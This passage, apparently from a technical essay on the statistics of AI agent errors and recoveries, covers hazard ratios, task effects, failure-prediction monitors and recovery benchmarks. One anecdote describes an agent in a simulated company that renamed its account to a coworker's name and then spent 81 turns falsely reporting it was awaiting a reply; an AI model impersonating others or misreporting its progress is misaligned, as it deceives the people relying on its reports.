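The same calculation for D gives 0.050, so the observed ratio is 1.09 when the true ratio is 2. D's runs on hard tasks drop out sooner, leaving D with an easier mix of tasks than C. Later, both agents have almost only easy tasks left, and the ratio rises back towards 2. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simulated trial with two kinds of patient, and recommends reading a hazard as the event rate among the survivors at each time, not as the risk of any individual.

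Assigning agents to tasks at random doesn't prevent this selection bias, because the groups are comparable only at the start. *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates* (Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda, 2026) makes this point about randomised trials. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized* (Post, van den Heuvel and Putter, 2022) shows that if the treatment effect also differs between individuals, a given observed hazard ratio is compatible with every value of the causal hazard ratio.

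Task effects solve the problem for C and D because they compare the agents within each task. Suppose each agent has 1,000 runs, half on each kind of task, and annotators follow each run until its first error or step 20. The expected counts are:

| | C: errors / working steps | D: errors / working steps | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 165 / 8,242 | 275 / 6,883 | 2.0 |
| Hard tasks | 491 / 2,454 | 500 / 1,250 | 2.0 |
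| All tasks together | 656 / 10,696 | 775 / 8,133 | 1.55 |

A Poisson regression without task effects estimates a ratio of 1.55. Adding an effect for each task recovers the true ratio of 2. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance which tasks are hard, but both agents have to attempt the same tasks. If each task has runs from only one agent, the correction depends on the assumed distribution of the random effects.

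Labelling every error, not just the first, also reduces the selection, because runs on hard tasks add working exposure again once the agent recovers, though runs that never recover still drop out. It is worth re-estimating the ratio in each band of steps after adding task effects. If the drift has gone, it came from the mix of tasks.

*Accelerated failure time* models are an alternative when the regression can't include task effects. In these models, a covariate stretches or shrinks the time to an event instead of multiplying its intensity. In the example, 47.7% of D's runs are still free of error after 5 steps, the same share as C's after 10. This factor of 2 in time holds for the mixture of tasks as well as for each kind of task. The factor is exact because the rates within each task are constant.

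### The debate over declining failure rates

The same selection is behind a debate about whether AI agents become less likely to fail the longer they work. The debate concerns data from METR, a research organisation that tests agents on tasks and records how long each task takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that the results are explained well by a constant failure rate for each minute a task takes a human. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

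In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^k),

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t and c sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and humans had about 0.37. In February, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all.

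The difference matters for forecasts. If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, then with a constant rate it would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and reach 99% reliability on tasks of up to 52 seconds. With k = 0.6, these figures become 35% and 3 seconds. Ord also warned that METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so forecasts of very high reliability remain deeply uncertain.

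A declining aggregate rate doesn't show that any single run becomes safer. Agent C's average error rate fell from 0.110 to 0.046 over ten steps, although no run's own rate changed. METR's data show even less about what happens within a run, because they record only how each run ended, and comparing task lengths means comparing different tasks. In a 2025 footnote, Ord raised the possibility that the average failure rate declines because some tasks are easier per minute than others, even though the rate within each task is constant.

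Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved the footnote's claim in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If tasks can differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 shows only that the shape within each task is 0.6 or more. Constant and rising failure rates within tasks fit the curve exactly as well as falling ones. When Zhao simulated tasks whose failure rates were constant within each task but differed between tasks, a Weibull fit gave k = 0.53.

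Repeated runs of the same task can show whether tasks differ greatly in difficulty, because if they do, runs of one task will mostly agree. Suppose an agent passes half the tasks with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Its overall pass rate is 50%, but two runs of the same task both pass 41% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if every task had the same pass probability. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends using this gap to check for hidden heterogeneity. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data are unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

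Zhao used the agreement between runs to estimate k within tasks. If difficulty has the same distribution at every task length, two runs both succeed at length t as often as one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) · t, which is twice the length for k = 1 and about 1.4 times the length for k = 2. Zhao compared runs from different batches and found a k clearly above 1, meaning a rising failure rate, for all five of the strongest models in METR's older dataset and for three of the five with enough data in the newer one. But in the newer dataset, the result disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when the analysis used only tasks that humans had been timed on.

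It also assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task on its own. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, where the first 24 steps of a 48-step task were identical to a 24-step task. The language model Qwen3-8B got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In three further experiments, one with a different model, lengthening the task also made its early steps less reliable. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

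The arithmetic runs were also checked step by step, which shows what happened within each run. At a constant error rate, the chance of getting 48 steps right is the square of the chance of getting 24 right. In the first experiment, the share of runs with all 48 steps right was 50 percentage points below that square, so in at least some runs errors came faster in the second half. Arithmetic without tools is very different from agent work, but these checks give direct evidence about single runs, which METR's success curves can't provide. The baseline curve in a rate regression can't provide it either until the analyst adds task effects.

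### Hard tasks and failing runs

A regression that predicts well may have learned only which tasks are hard. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, using monitors that try to predict during a run whether it will fail. The standard measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

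An agent solved one coding task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. If each run's risk score is its task's failure rate, the AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.50 within either task, because all ten attempts at a task have the same score.

The same thing happens in large datasets. More than 99.93% of the pairs behind the pooled score compare runs of different tasks or different models. On 80,036 coding runs, a predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and, again, 0.500 within tasks. A predictor that used the first five turns scored 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within tasks. On another 67,074 coding runs from a stronger model, the within-task score stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 even after twenty turns.

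Early monitors generally scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within tasks. In simulations with fixed token budgets on one of the datasets, stopping runs early helped only when a monitor scored at least about 0.84 to 0.93. Among coding runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task score rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Failures were also easier to predict for weaker models, although the models differed in other ways.

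To apply the same test to errors, the analyst compares runs of one task by one agent and checks whether those with higher predicted error rates err sooner. If the covariates describe only the agent and the task, all these runs have the same predicted rate, so the score must be 0.5. The analyst can still use the regression to compare agents, but not to decide which run to interrupt.

Covariates that describe the run must also be available when the prediction is made. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested a published monitor a quarter of the way through each run, which requires knowing how long the run will be. The monitor scored 0.630 there, compared with 0.566 at a fixed turn with about as much of the run visible.

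### Repeated errors within one run

In the four-state chain, an agent that has recovered is as likely to err as one that has just started. Agents' errors come in clusters, but that alone doesn't contradict the chain, where errors also cluster because they last for several steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. The chain predicts a similar ratio, 20 for agent A from the first section and 8 for agent B, if every step in the error state counts as wrong.

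Wang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent in a simulated company needed information from a coworker. The agent renamed its own account to the coworker's name, sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. In the table of transitions, this is one long error interval, and counting each turn as a new error would greatly inflate λ. Rahman and colleagues similarly distinguish root errors from cascades, which are consequences of earlier errors. Two AI judges agreed only moderately on which errors were roots and which were cascades (κ = 0.64).

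A higher error rate after a complete recovery would contradict the chain. The analyst can test for this by adding the number of earlier errors in the run as a covariate, but the result means little without task effects. In the example with easy and hard tasks, suppose C recovers equally often from errors of both kinds. Runs with an error in the first ten steps are mostly on hard tasks, so their average error rate after recovery is 0.169, compared with 0.046 for runs without an early error. The first rate is 3.7 times the second, although no error caused another. ReInBench's finding about repeated errors of the same type has the same weakness.

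If the coefficient for earlier errors remains large after the analyst adds task effects, two explanations remain. The run may have been prone to errors from the start, for example because of a bad plan, or the first error may have done lasting damage, such as filling the context with failed attempts. A random effect for each run represents the first explanation and the covariate for earlier errors represents the second, but few runs have enough errors to separate them. Restarting the agent from a saved state, with and without the failed attempts in its context, would separate them directly.

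Either way, the formula for the pass rate, P = s/(s + λ(1−r)), no longer holds, because its derivation treats a recovered run as a fresh one. The analyst has to estimate the pass rate by simulating runs. Intervals should also allow for the dependence, for example by resampling whole tasks with all their runs instead of single steps.

### Error counts that vary too much

A run's expected number of errors is the fitted error rate added up over its working steps. A run with 40 working steps at a rate of 0.05 should have 2 errors on average, so if it has 5, its *martingale residual* is 3. Dividing the sum of the squared residuals by the sum of the expected counts gives a dispersion ratio, which should be close to 1 over many runs if the fitted rates are right. The analyst has to calculate this ratio from run totals, because single intervals have at most one event each and so can't show excess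 variation.

Suppose every run by agent C has ten working steps. Half the runs are on easy tasks, where the expected number of errors is 0.2, and half are on hard tasks, where it is 2. A regression without task effects predicts the average, 1.1 errors, for every run. Because the expected count differs between tasks, the variance is 1.1 + 0.81 = 1.91 and the dispersion ratio is 1.7. The regression also predicts that 33% of runs have no errors, but 48% do. Its standard errors are too small by a factor of about 1.3.

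Adding up the residuals by task helps find the cause of the excess variation. If a few tasks have large totals, the remedy is to add task effects to the regression. If the residuals rise with a covariate such as context length, that covariate is missing from the regression or has a curved effect. If excess variation remains after these changes, a random effect for each run or a negative binomial distribution can account for it. Multiplying the standard errors by the square root of the dispersion ratio is a quick fix, but it doesn't correct estimated rate ratios that unmeasured difficulty has biased towards 1.

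### TraceToChain and its two tests

Each check so far looks for one particular fault. There is no standard test of whether a multi-state model fits as a whole, and *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (2025) lists validation among the field's unsolved problems. For agents, the most developed attempt at testing overall fit is TraceToChain, the software behind *Measuring the Unmeasurable*. It groups steps with similar features into states, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and estimates the probability of each move between them.

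TraceToChain fits a separate model to each agent framework. It computes uncertainty intervals by giving each row of transition probabilities its own Dirichlet posterior. The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. In one example, the probability of moving straight from a retry to success is 0.034, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.092. Resampling whole runs gives intervals of similar width, about 0.1 for a typical transition.

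A chain has to pass two tests. The first compares it with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two. The comparison uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The second is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the predicted and observed distributions of the number of steps to success.

Both tests are necessary. On 15 simulated datasets from second-order chains, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none and the AIC rejected all of them. The combined rule also correctly accepted all 30 datasets from first-order chains. In the main validation, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* simulated 400 runs for each of seven frameworks, fitted a chain to half of them and predicted the other half. All seven chains passed. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by a given step was off by at most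 5.3 percentage points.

The validation shows that the software can recover a Markov chain from noisy data, but not that real agents behave like Markov chains, because a Markov chain generated every run in the validation. Real runs from SWE-bench and τ-bench remain untested. The held-out test also didn't mix easy and hard tasks within a framework, and such a mixture would probably look like second-order dependence. With 100 successful runs, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would miss most gaps smaller than about 14 percentage points.

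### Simulating runs from the regression

*Posterior predictive simulation* extends these tests to a regression with covariates. The analyst draws one set of parameters from the posterior and simulates a new version of every run, with the same agent, task and step limit. Each simulated run starts in the working state and moves according to the fitted intensities until it succeeds, fails or reaches the limit, so the model needs equations for success and failure as well as for errors and recoveries. Repeating the simulation with perhaps 500 draws shows how much each summary of the data should vary if the regression is right.

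Useful summaries include:

| Summary to compare | Likely cause of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Errors in each band of steps, by scaffold | Ratios that change with the step number |
| Share of runs without errors | Missing differences between tasks or runs |
| How often two runs of one task both pass | Too little variation between tasks |
| Number of steps from error to recovery | A recovery rate that changes as errors age |
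| Error rate after the first recovery | Dependence on earlier errors |
| Share of runs that have succeeded by each step | Wrong success or failure rates |

The check in the last row replaces TraceToChain's Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and the check on errors after a recovery partly replaces its AIC test. Simulation can also reveal that two models both fit badly, which the AIC can miss because it only ranks them. *Goodness-of-Fit Checks for Joint Models* (Rizopoulos, Taylor and Kardys, 2026) applied predictive checks to medical models that combine repeated measurements with the time to an event. In simulated data, the checks revealed faults that standard information criteria had missed.

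The random effects need their own check because the analyst never observes them directly. *Survivor average causal effects for continuous time* (2019) compares simulated and observed survival curves for each treatment group, and uses a separate measure for the random effects. A simple check for agents is to plot the estimated task effects. Two clear groups, as in the example of easy and hard tasks, would suggest that a single normal distribution doesn't describe the task effects and that the model needs a covariate for task type.

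The simulation should keep the estimated task effects to test whether the regression describes these runs, and draw new ones to test how it would do on similar tasks. Passing the first test is weak evidence, since the parameters were fitted to the same runs.

### Predicting an agent or benchmark left out of the fit

A stricter check is to predict data not used in the fit. The choice of data to leave out depends on how the regression will be used. To test forecasts for new tasks, the analyst has to leave out every run of some tasks, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did. If runs of one task appear in both the fit and the test, the regression can predict well because it has already estimated that task's difficulty. To test forecasts for a new model, the analyst leaves out all of one model's runs.

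The prediction for a new model must include the uncertainty about its random effect. Suppose the regression puts the average recovery rate at 0.10, and a model left out of the fit has 200 error steps. We would expect about 20 recoveries, but it has 10. If every model had the average rate, the chance of 10 or fewer would be only 1%. But if models' log recovery rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, the chance is about 10%, so the result is no reason to distrust the regression.

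After repeating this for each model, the analyst can count how many results fall inside their 95% prediction intervals. If too many fall outside, the estimated spread between models is too small or the regression lacks an important interaction, such as model by scaffold. If nearly all fall inside but the intervals are too wide to be useful, the regression needs a covariate that helps predict results for new models, such as release date. The prediction errors should also be smaller than those from predicting the average rate on each task.

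Transferring results to a new setting can be worse than starting with no information. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used one model's success rates to choose which tasks a second model should attempt with a limited token budget. When both models had run on the same 500 tasks, their success rates had a correlation of 0.86, and the second model solved 162 tasks, compared with 173 under a policy given that model's true success rates in advance. But when the information came from a different collection of coding runs, the model solved 46 tasks, compared with 53 when the policy started with no information.

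When the model predicts a left-out benchmark poorly, the pattern of errors helps identify the cause. If the predicted rates are off by the same factor for every agent, the model only needs a separate baseline for that benchmark. If they are wrong for only some agents, either those agents behave differently on that benchmark or the runs were labelled inconsistently. Relabelling a sample of runs can show which.

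## Comparing agents on rates

A regression that passes these checks can be used to compare agents. The raw rates in the agents' logs are a poor basis for this because agents rarely run on the same mix of tasks, and even on the same tasks they make different errors. A fair comparison holds the mix of tasks fixed when comparing error rates (λ) and, as far as possible, the mix of errors fixed when comparing recovery rates (μ).

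### Standardised rates

Suppose agent E ran mostly on coding tasks and agent F mostly on web tasks:

| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on web tasks | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Error rate on coding tasks | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Share of working steps spent on coding | 80% | 20% |
| Raw error rate | 0.068 | 0.044 |
| Standardised error rate (half coding) | 0.050 | 0.065 |

F errs more often than E on both kinds of task, but its raw error rate is 35% lower because it spent most of its steps on the easier kind. A *standardised rate* removes this effect by averaging each agent's predicted rates with the same weights. If the weights assume half the working steps are on each kind of task, F's standardised error rate is 1.3 times E's.

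Demographers use this method to compare death rates in younger and older populations. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) describes how Evelyn Kitagawa, in 1955, divided the difference between two raw rates into a part due to the rates and a part due to the make-up of the populations. F's raw error rate is 0.024 lower than E's. In Kitagawa's terms, F's higher rates on each kind of task add 0.015, and its easier mix of tasks subtracts 0.039. The 0.015 is also the difference between the two standardised rates when the standard is the average of the two mixes, as *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026) notes.

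For recoveries, the weights are shares of error steps, broken down by error type and task type. The best mix of tasks is usually the one the agent will face in use. If the regression has no interaction between agent and task type, the ratio between two agents is the same for every mix. If one agent is better at web tasks and the other at coding, a different mix could reverse the ranking, so the analyst should report a ratio for each task type.

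### From ratios to pass probabilities

An earlier example compared the same model in two scaffolds on the same tasks, and found fewer errors but slower recoveries in the new one. Here it is again with successes and failures added:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Ratio (95% interval) | Probability that the new rate is lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors / working steps | 60 / 1,200 | 42 / 1,200 | 0.70 (0.47 to 1.04) | 96% |
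| Successes / working steps | 60 / 1,200 | 60 / 1,200 | 1.00 (0.70 to 1.43) | 50% |
| Recoveries / error steps | 40 / 400 | 30 / 500 | 0.60 (0.37 to 0.96) | 98% |
| Failures / error steps | 20 / 400 | 12 / 500 | 0.48 (0.23 to 0.98) | 98% |

In a Bayesian fit, the last column is the share of posterior draws in which the new scaffold has the lower rate. These figures are based on weak priors.

The error ratio favors the new scaffold and the recovery ratio favors the old one, so these ratios don't show which scaffold is better. The pass-probability formula for the four-state chain combines all four rates and gives a pass probability of 75% for the old scaffold and 83% for the new one. Recovery is slower in the new scaffold, but errors become fatal less than half as fast, so the share of errors that end in recovery rises from 67% to 71%. The probability that the new scaffold has the higher pass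 probability is about 89%.

Rates have to be converted to pass rates before averaging over tasks. Take an agent that succeeds at rate 0.05 on every task and makes unrecovered errors at rate 0.01 on easy tasks and 0.20 on hard ones. It passes 83% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, so it passes 52% of an even mix. Putting the average rate of unrecovered errors, 0.105, into the formula gives only 32%.

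The last step is to compare the predicted and observed pass rates. In the scaffold example they agree exactly, at 60 of 80 runs and 60 of 72, but this is not evidence for the model. When every run ends in success or failure, λ(1−r) equals the number of failures divided by the working steps, so the formula reduces to the observed pass rate. The check is informative only if the analyst predicts runs left out of the fit, or if the regression shares effects between agents. If agents pass more often than predicted, the grader may be accepting runs with uncorrected errors. In ReInBench, for instance, Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 18.0% of the runs in which they recovered from only some of their errors. If agents pass less often than predicted, crashes or step limits may be ending their runs.

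Analysts should publish rates as well as ratios. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, proved that two recovery actions with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 produce the same pattern of winners as two with 0.2 and 0.1. They also restarted three GPT-5.6 models from 12 failed coding runs and had each model retry, verify its work or hand over to another agent. For one model, Luna, two independent sets of runs agreed on the best action 85.4% of the time, but the chosen action succeeded in only 1.4% of new runs. The two sets agreed because every action had failed and tied at zero.

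### Splitting a gap in pass rates

Agent A from the first section has s = 0.05, λ = 0.05 and r = 0.5, and passes 66.7% of its runs. Suppose an improved version has λ = 0.04 and r = 0.7, and passes 80.6%. The developers want to know how much of the 14-point gain comes from fewer errors.

Lowering the error rate λ alone raises the pass rate to 71.4%, while raising the recovery rate r alone raises it to 76.9%. Making the other change as well adds the rest of the gain. Lowering λ adds less once r has been raised, because an agent that recovers well loses less from each error.

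| Order of the changes | Points from fewer errors | Points from better recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Errors first | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| Recovery first | 3.7 | 10.3 |
| Average | 4.2 | 9.7 |

*Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) explains that using a single order assigns the entire joint effect of the two changes to one of them. Here the joint effect is only −1.0 points, so the order matters little. Averaging the two orders splits the joint effect equally between the changes.

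*Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) applies the same averaging, known as the Shapley value, to medical multi-state models. It switches groups of transitions from the control patients' intensities to the treated patients' in every order and averages each group's effect across the orders, so that the effects add up to the total effect. Seven groups require 2⁷ = 128 combinations, while the agent chain has four intensities and so requires only 2⁴ = 16.

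Treating μ and δ separately is worthwhile because r depends on both. If agent A starts with μ and δ both at 0.05, r could reach 0.7 either because μ rose to 0.117 or because δ fell to 0.021.

Splitting the gap in log odds gives contributions that don't depend on the order. The odds of passing are s/[λ(1−r)], so changes in the log odds add up. Fewer errors contribute log(0.05/0.04) = 0.22 and better recovery contributes log(0.5/0.3) = 0.51, or 30% and 70% of the total. The averaged percentage points have almost the same proportions. Percentage points are easier to explain to most readers, but log odds are a useful check when the gap is large. Repeating either calculation for each posterior draw gives intervals for the contributions.

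Averaging the two orders can also hide a disagreement between them. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) shows that a contribution can be positive with one group as the reference and negative with the other. In the chain, the contributions of λ and r keep the same sign in both orders, since fewer errors and better recovery always help, but the contribution of the task mix can change sign. If agent G errs more on coding tasks than on web tasks and agent H does the reverse, a shift from web to coding tasks raises G's error rate and lowers H's. The average of the two effects could be close to zero even though the mix affects both agents' error rates, so the analyst should report both orders.

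### Each agent makes its own errors

Fixing the mix of tasks doesn't make recovery rates comparable. As in the earlier example of a scaffold that prevented easy errors, an agent that errs less may be left with harder errors. Consider a weak agent that makes many easy errors and a strong agent that avoids most of them:

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors recovered | 56 of 80 (70%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
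| Hard errors recovered | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All errors recovered | 58 of 100 (58%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Standardised to the pooled errors | 52% | 68% |

The strong agent recovers more often from both easy and hard errors, but less often overall because two thirds of its errors are hard. If we apply each agent's two recovery rates to the agents' combined 90 easy and 40 hard errors, the strong agent ranks higher.

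Standardising by error type only partly solves the problem. Easy errors carry 69% of the weight, but the strong agent made only ten of them, so the 95% interval for its recovery rate on them is wide, from about 60% to 98%. The types may also be too broad. If the strong agent's hard errors are harder than the weak agent's, the standardised figures still understate the strong agent's ability.

Comparing agents on shared tasks has the same limitation. Duan and colleagues compared three models on the same computer tasks, but each model faced its own errors. Among the tasks on which at least one model recovered from all its errors, all three did so on 7.8% and only one did on 52.9%. Part of that spread is chance, since most models attempted each task once. But the errors that different models made on the same task may also have differed widely in difficulty.

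To forecast an agent's pass rate, the analyst should use the errors the agent will actually make. The standardised figure is for judging how well the agent recovers from a given error.

### Starting every agent from the same error

The stronger remedy is again to restart every agent from the same saved error. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes an early version based on failed command-line runs by GPT-4o-mini. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest pass rate when starting afresh (34.8%) but came third when taking over the failed runs. GPT-5 passed only 20.2% of tasks when starting afresh but came first when taking over. Models did worst when they received the full record of the failed attempt, and better when they received only the files it left behind.

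The average pass rate fell from 26.3% when agents started afresh to 11.2% when they started from the failed runs. The choice of tasks may explain some of that fall, because GPT-4o-mini had already failed every task used for recovery. A failed run can also contain several errors, so the results don't show how agents recover from a particular one.

*UndoBench* (2026) instead inserts a known fault by withholding the confirmation that an action succeeded. Agents succeeded without the fault in 83.5% of 2,880 paired trials, and recovered from the fault in 46.7% of those. The three recovery methods it compares all succeeded in 802 of 960 trials without faults. Simple retries recovered in 42.8% of those 802, and a method that makes repeated calls harmless recovered in 53.5%. Inserted faults are easy to control, but they may not resemble the errors that agents make themselves.

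SecondChance, the benchmark by Dokme and colleagues, uses agents' own errors. Ten open-weight models first attempted 487 tasks from τ²-bench (customer service), BFCL (scripted tool requests) and AppWorld (personal apps). A program replayed the 4,568 runs, successful and failed, and flagged 1,886 changes that departed from the reference solution. A fixed procedure selected 129 of these changes, balancing kinds of error and model sizes without taking later recoveries into account. Dokme and colleagues saved the environment and the conversation just after each selected error.

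Twelve models then resumed from these checkpoints, for a total of 5,760 continuations, each with one of four levels of help: no help, a notice that an earlier action was a mistake, the location of that action, or a repair plan. A complete recovery required the agent to correct the error, leave other protected data intact and pass the task. In customer service, the agent also had to tell the user about the error, follow the service policy and make no false claims.

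| Errors corrected / complete recoveries | No help | Notice | Location | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 21% / 16% | 21% / 15% | 27% / 16% | 43% / 27% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% / 3% | 4% / 4% | 3% / 3% | 16% / 12% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 19% / 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 14% / 3% |
| All 12 models | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 11% / 5% |

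The best model completed only 16% of recoveries without help. Telling most models that an error had occurred, or where, made almost no difference, so detecting the error was not their main difficulty. They did better with a plan, but often still didn't complete the recovery. In customer service, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 errors with a plan but completed none of the recoveries, because the user's request remained unmet each time. GPT-6.1-sol completed 13 of its 16.

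The ranking of agents can depend on which of these outcomes counts as recovery. On BFCL with a plan, GPT-6.1-sol corrected errors more often than Gemma-4-31B (43% against 30%) but completed recovery less often (19% against 24%). In 13 of the 84 BFCL runs with a plan where the agent corrected the error, it later undid the correction.

Task success was a poor indicator of recovery, since only 44 of the 84 successful AppWorld continuations were complete recoveries and the other 40 left the error in place.

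The percentages in the table still need some standardising, because the two GPT models ran only on the 75 checkpoints from τ²-bench and BFCL. With a repair plan, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama-3.3-70B each corrected 14 of those 75. The table shows 19% for GPT-5.4-mini and 14% for Llama-3.3-70B because Llama's rate also covers other checkpoints.

Dokme and colleagues report shares of runs, not rates, but the same design could give μ. Every continuation starts in the error state, so the estimate would be the number of corrections divided by the total number of agent calls made before the correction or the end of the run. Slow or failed recovery also adds calls. On errors with a known fix in τ²-bench and BFCL, GPT-6.1-sol with a plan used 21 calls per complete recovery and Llama-3.3-70B with a plan used 415, including the calls in failed attempts.

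Because the agents shared a starting point, most inherited a conversation that another model had written, and they may handle their own mistakes differently. The checkpoints don't reflect how often each error occurs, so the 16% isn't an estimate of how often GPT-6.1-sol recovers in ordinary use. An analyst could weight the results by how often each agent makes each kind of error in its own runs, but only for the kinds that the checkpoints cover.

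### The same error message in a different place

Recovery from the same error can still change with the scaffold. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) varied how an agent learns that a tool call has failed. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of failure. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct it after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after a permanent one.

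When the error message stayed in the tool's output, five of the six models in the first experiment repeated the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases. Moving the message into a note in the user's turn and removing the failed call from the history made these five models act correctly almost every time. But the same change made Llama models do worse. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after a permanent failure in 95% of cases with the unaltered history, but in only 2% with the change and an added sentence stating what to do. When the failed call stayed in the history and the same note went in a new user turn, the model stopped in 100% of cases.

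The position of the message is a scaffold feature, and its effect on recovery depends on the model. A regression with only additive terms would miss this dependence. The experiment is also a good template for measuring such effects, because each comparison starts from the same failure and the models decode deterministically, so any change in the next action comes from how the message arrives.

Better next actions didn't always lead to more completed tasks. Woo and colleagues built the new-turn version into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, it raised the pass rate after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. Most of the gain came from temporary failures. On Loud/Quiet, a set of longer tasks, it made no measurable difference. The software has to recognise the kind of failure from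 the text, and it gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. Guidance from a client that knew the exact fault did another 17 to 19 points better, even though that guidance stayed in the tool's output.

Recovery advice can also do harm. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) inserted tool errors into software-project tasks and compared advice with a neutral reminder. Advice changed the success rate by −8.3, 0.0 and +1.1 points in three comparisons, though missing results leave the last two inconclusive. A revised policy later reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs, against 142 of 192 with neutral feedback. Scaffold developers therefore have to test both the wording of the advice and where it appears.

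### When several tool calls run at once

The four-state chain assumes that a run is either working or in error. An agent that makes several tool calls in parallel can be in both states at once, because one branch of the task may fail while another continues. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) studies this case. It represents each task as a graph of subtasks, with links showing which must finish before others can start, and gives the agent a partly completed graph that contains errors. The agent must diagnose what went wrong and produce a new plan.

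ParaRecover has 10,626 such cases with 14 types of error. Some contain only a recent error, and others contain errors that have spread over several rounds. A language model scores the diagnosis, most of the repair strategy and the structure of the new plan. Its scores were identical to human scores 81% of the time.

| Cases with recent errors only | Structure | Diagnosis | Repair strategy | Average | Pass rate |
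|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6 | 78.9 | 55.2 | 69.2 | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.5 | 81.8 | 41.2 | 60.2 | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.6 | 57.1 | 25.7 | 43.5 | 91.8% |

The pass rates are within three points of each other, but the average scores range from 43.5 to 69.2. GPT-5.2 has the best diagnosis score in the table but a much lower score for repair strategy, a difference that can't be seen in its pass rate. Low strategy scores are partly due to agents often taking more rounds than necessary to finish the task.

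The type of error mattered as well. On recent errors, DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 84.3 for diagnosing wrong parameters and 69.3 for diagnosing redundant calls, which usually produce no error message. GPT-4o-mini scored 57.4 and 31.9, respectively. A comparison that ignored error types would favour whichever agent made more wrong-parameter errors.

These scores measure the quality of one response, not how many steps an agent takes to recover, so they can't replace μ. To estimate μ for parallel work, an analyst could give each branch its own working and error states, plus a blocked state for when it is waiting for another branch's output. Steps spent waiting would then be excluded from the exposure for both errors and recoveries.

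### Rates or pass rates?

An automatic grader can usually produce pass rates, which gives them a strong practical advantage. To measure the recovery of two web agents, Shahnovsky and Dror first had to complete 794 tasks by hand. The agents recovered from 36% and 31% of their deviations on average, and their success rates were 38.4% and 36.3%. Both measures ranked the agents in the same order, so the extra work added little to the choice between them.

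Some ways of measuring errors take less work, but they miss many errors. *LiveClawBench* describes the error rate from its keyword search as a lower bound because the search does not detect errors of meaning.

Rates can also need more data. With the usual 80% power, detecting the 14-point gap between agent A and its improved version takes about 150 runs of each. Detecting the change in the share of errors recovered, from 50% to 70%, takes about 140 runs of each, with every error labelled. Detecting the change in the error rate, from 0.05 to 0.04, takes 315 errors per agent, or nearly 490 runs. A small team with a fixed budget may therefore find that the new version is better long before it has enough runs to explain why.

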